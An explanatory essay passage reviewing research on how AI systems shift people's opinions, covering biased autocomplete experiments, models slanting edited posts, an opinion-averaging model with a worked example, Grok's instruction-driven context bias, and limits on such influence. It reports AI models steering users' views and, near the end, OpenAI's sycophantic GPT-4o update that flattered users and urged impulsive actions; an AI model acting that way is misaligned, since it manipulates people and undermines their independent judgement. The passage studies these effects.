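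In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues gave participants a writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of an issue. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, and that warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift. One possible reason is that people had written the biased views themselves.

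Models can also introduce a bias that nobody intended. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, 2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts while keeping their meaning. The models tended to make posts more favourable to gun control, for example, and less favourable to atheism.

To see how such edits might add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the posts they read, after an AI has edited them. Let x₀ be everyone's original opinion, λ the weight they give it, ν the opinion that the AI pulls towards, and s the share of the distance by which it moves each post. Opinions then settle at

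(λ·x₀ + (1 − λ)·s·ν) / (1 − (1 − λ)(1 − s)).

If everyone starts at 50 out of 100 and the AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 90, a post at 50 becomes 52. People who give their original opinion a weight of 20% end up at about 57, so the two-point bias more than triples. If they give it a weight of 50%, they end up at 52 and the bias doesn't grow. Whether a small bias matters depends largely on how stubborn people are. The example assumes that the AI edits every post, which is far from true today.

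The same study examined a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains other people's posts. When the researchers used X's published instructions, Grok supplied supporting context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline in those instructions. Changing one sentence costs X almost nothing, and the change applies to everyone who uses the feature.

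People don't automatically adopt a model's errors. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about 33% of the time. That is a large effect for an answer given without reasons, but the faces were ambiguous.

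Spiro looked for a similar influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the forecasts didn't move detectably towards the models' forecasts, once he allowed for both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it could easily have missed a modest influence. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a field experiment in which simple chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online. Those people's behaviour didn't measurably change.

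A persuader with many listeners also has a reputation to lose. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when people had first read that it might be politically biased. A single news report about a biased assistant could therefore reduce its influence on many users at once, whereas a fraudster exposed by one victim can move on to the next. But someone has to discover the bias first, and the warnings in the autocomplete experiments didn't help.

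Repair is also less complete for people than for models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that flattered users also encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone within days, but it couldn't undo decisions users had made in the meantime.
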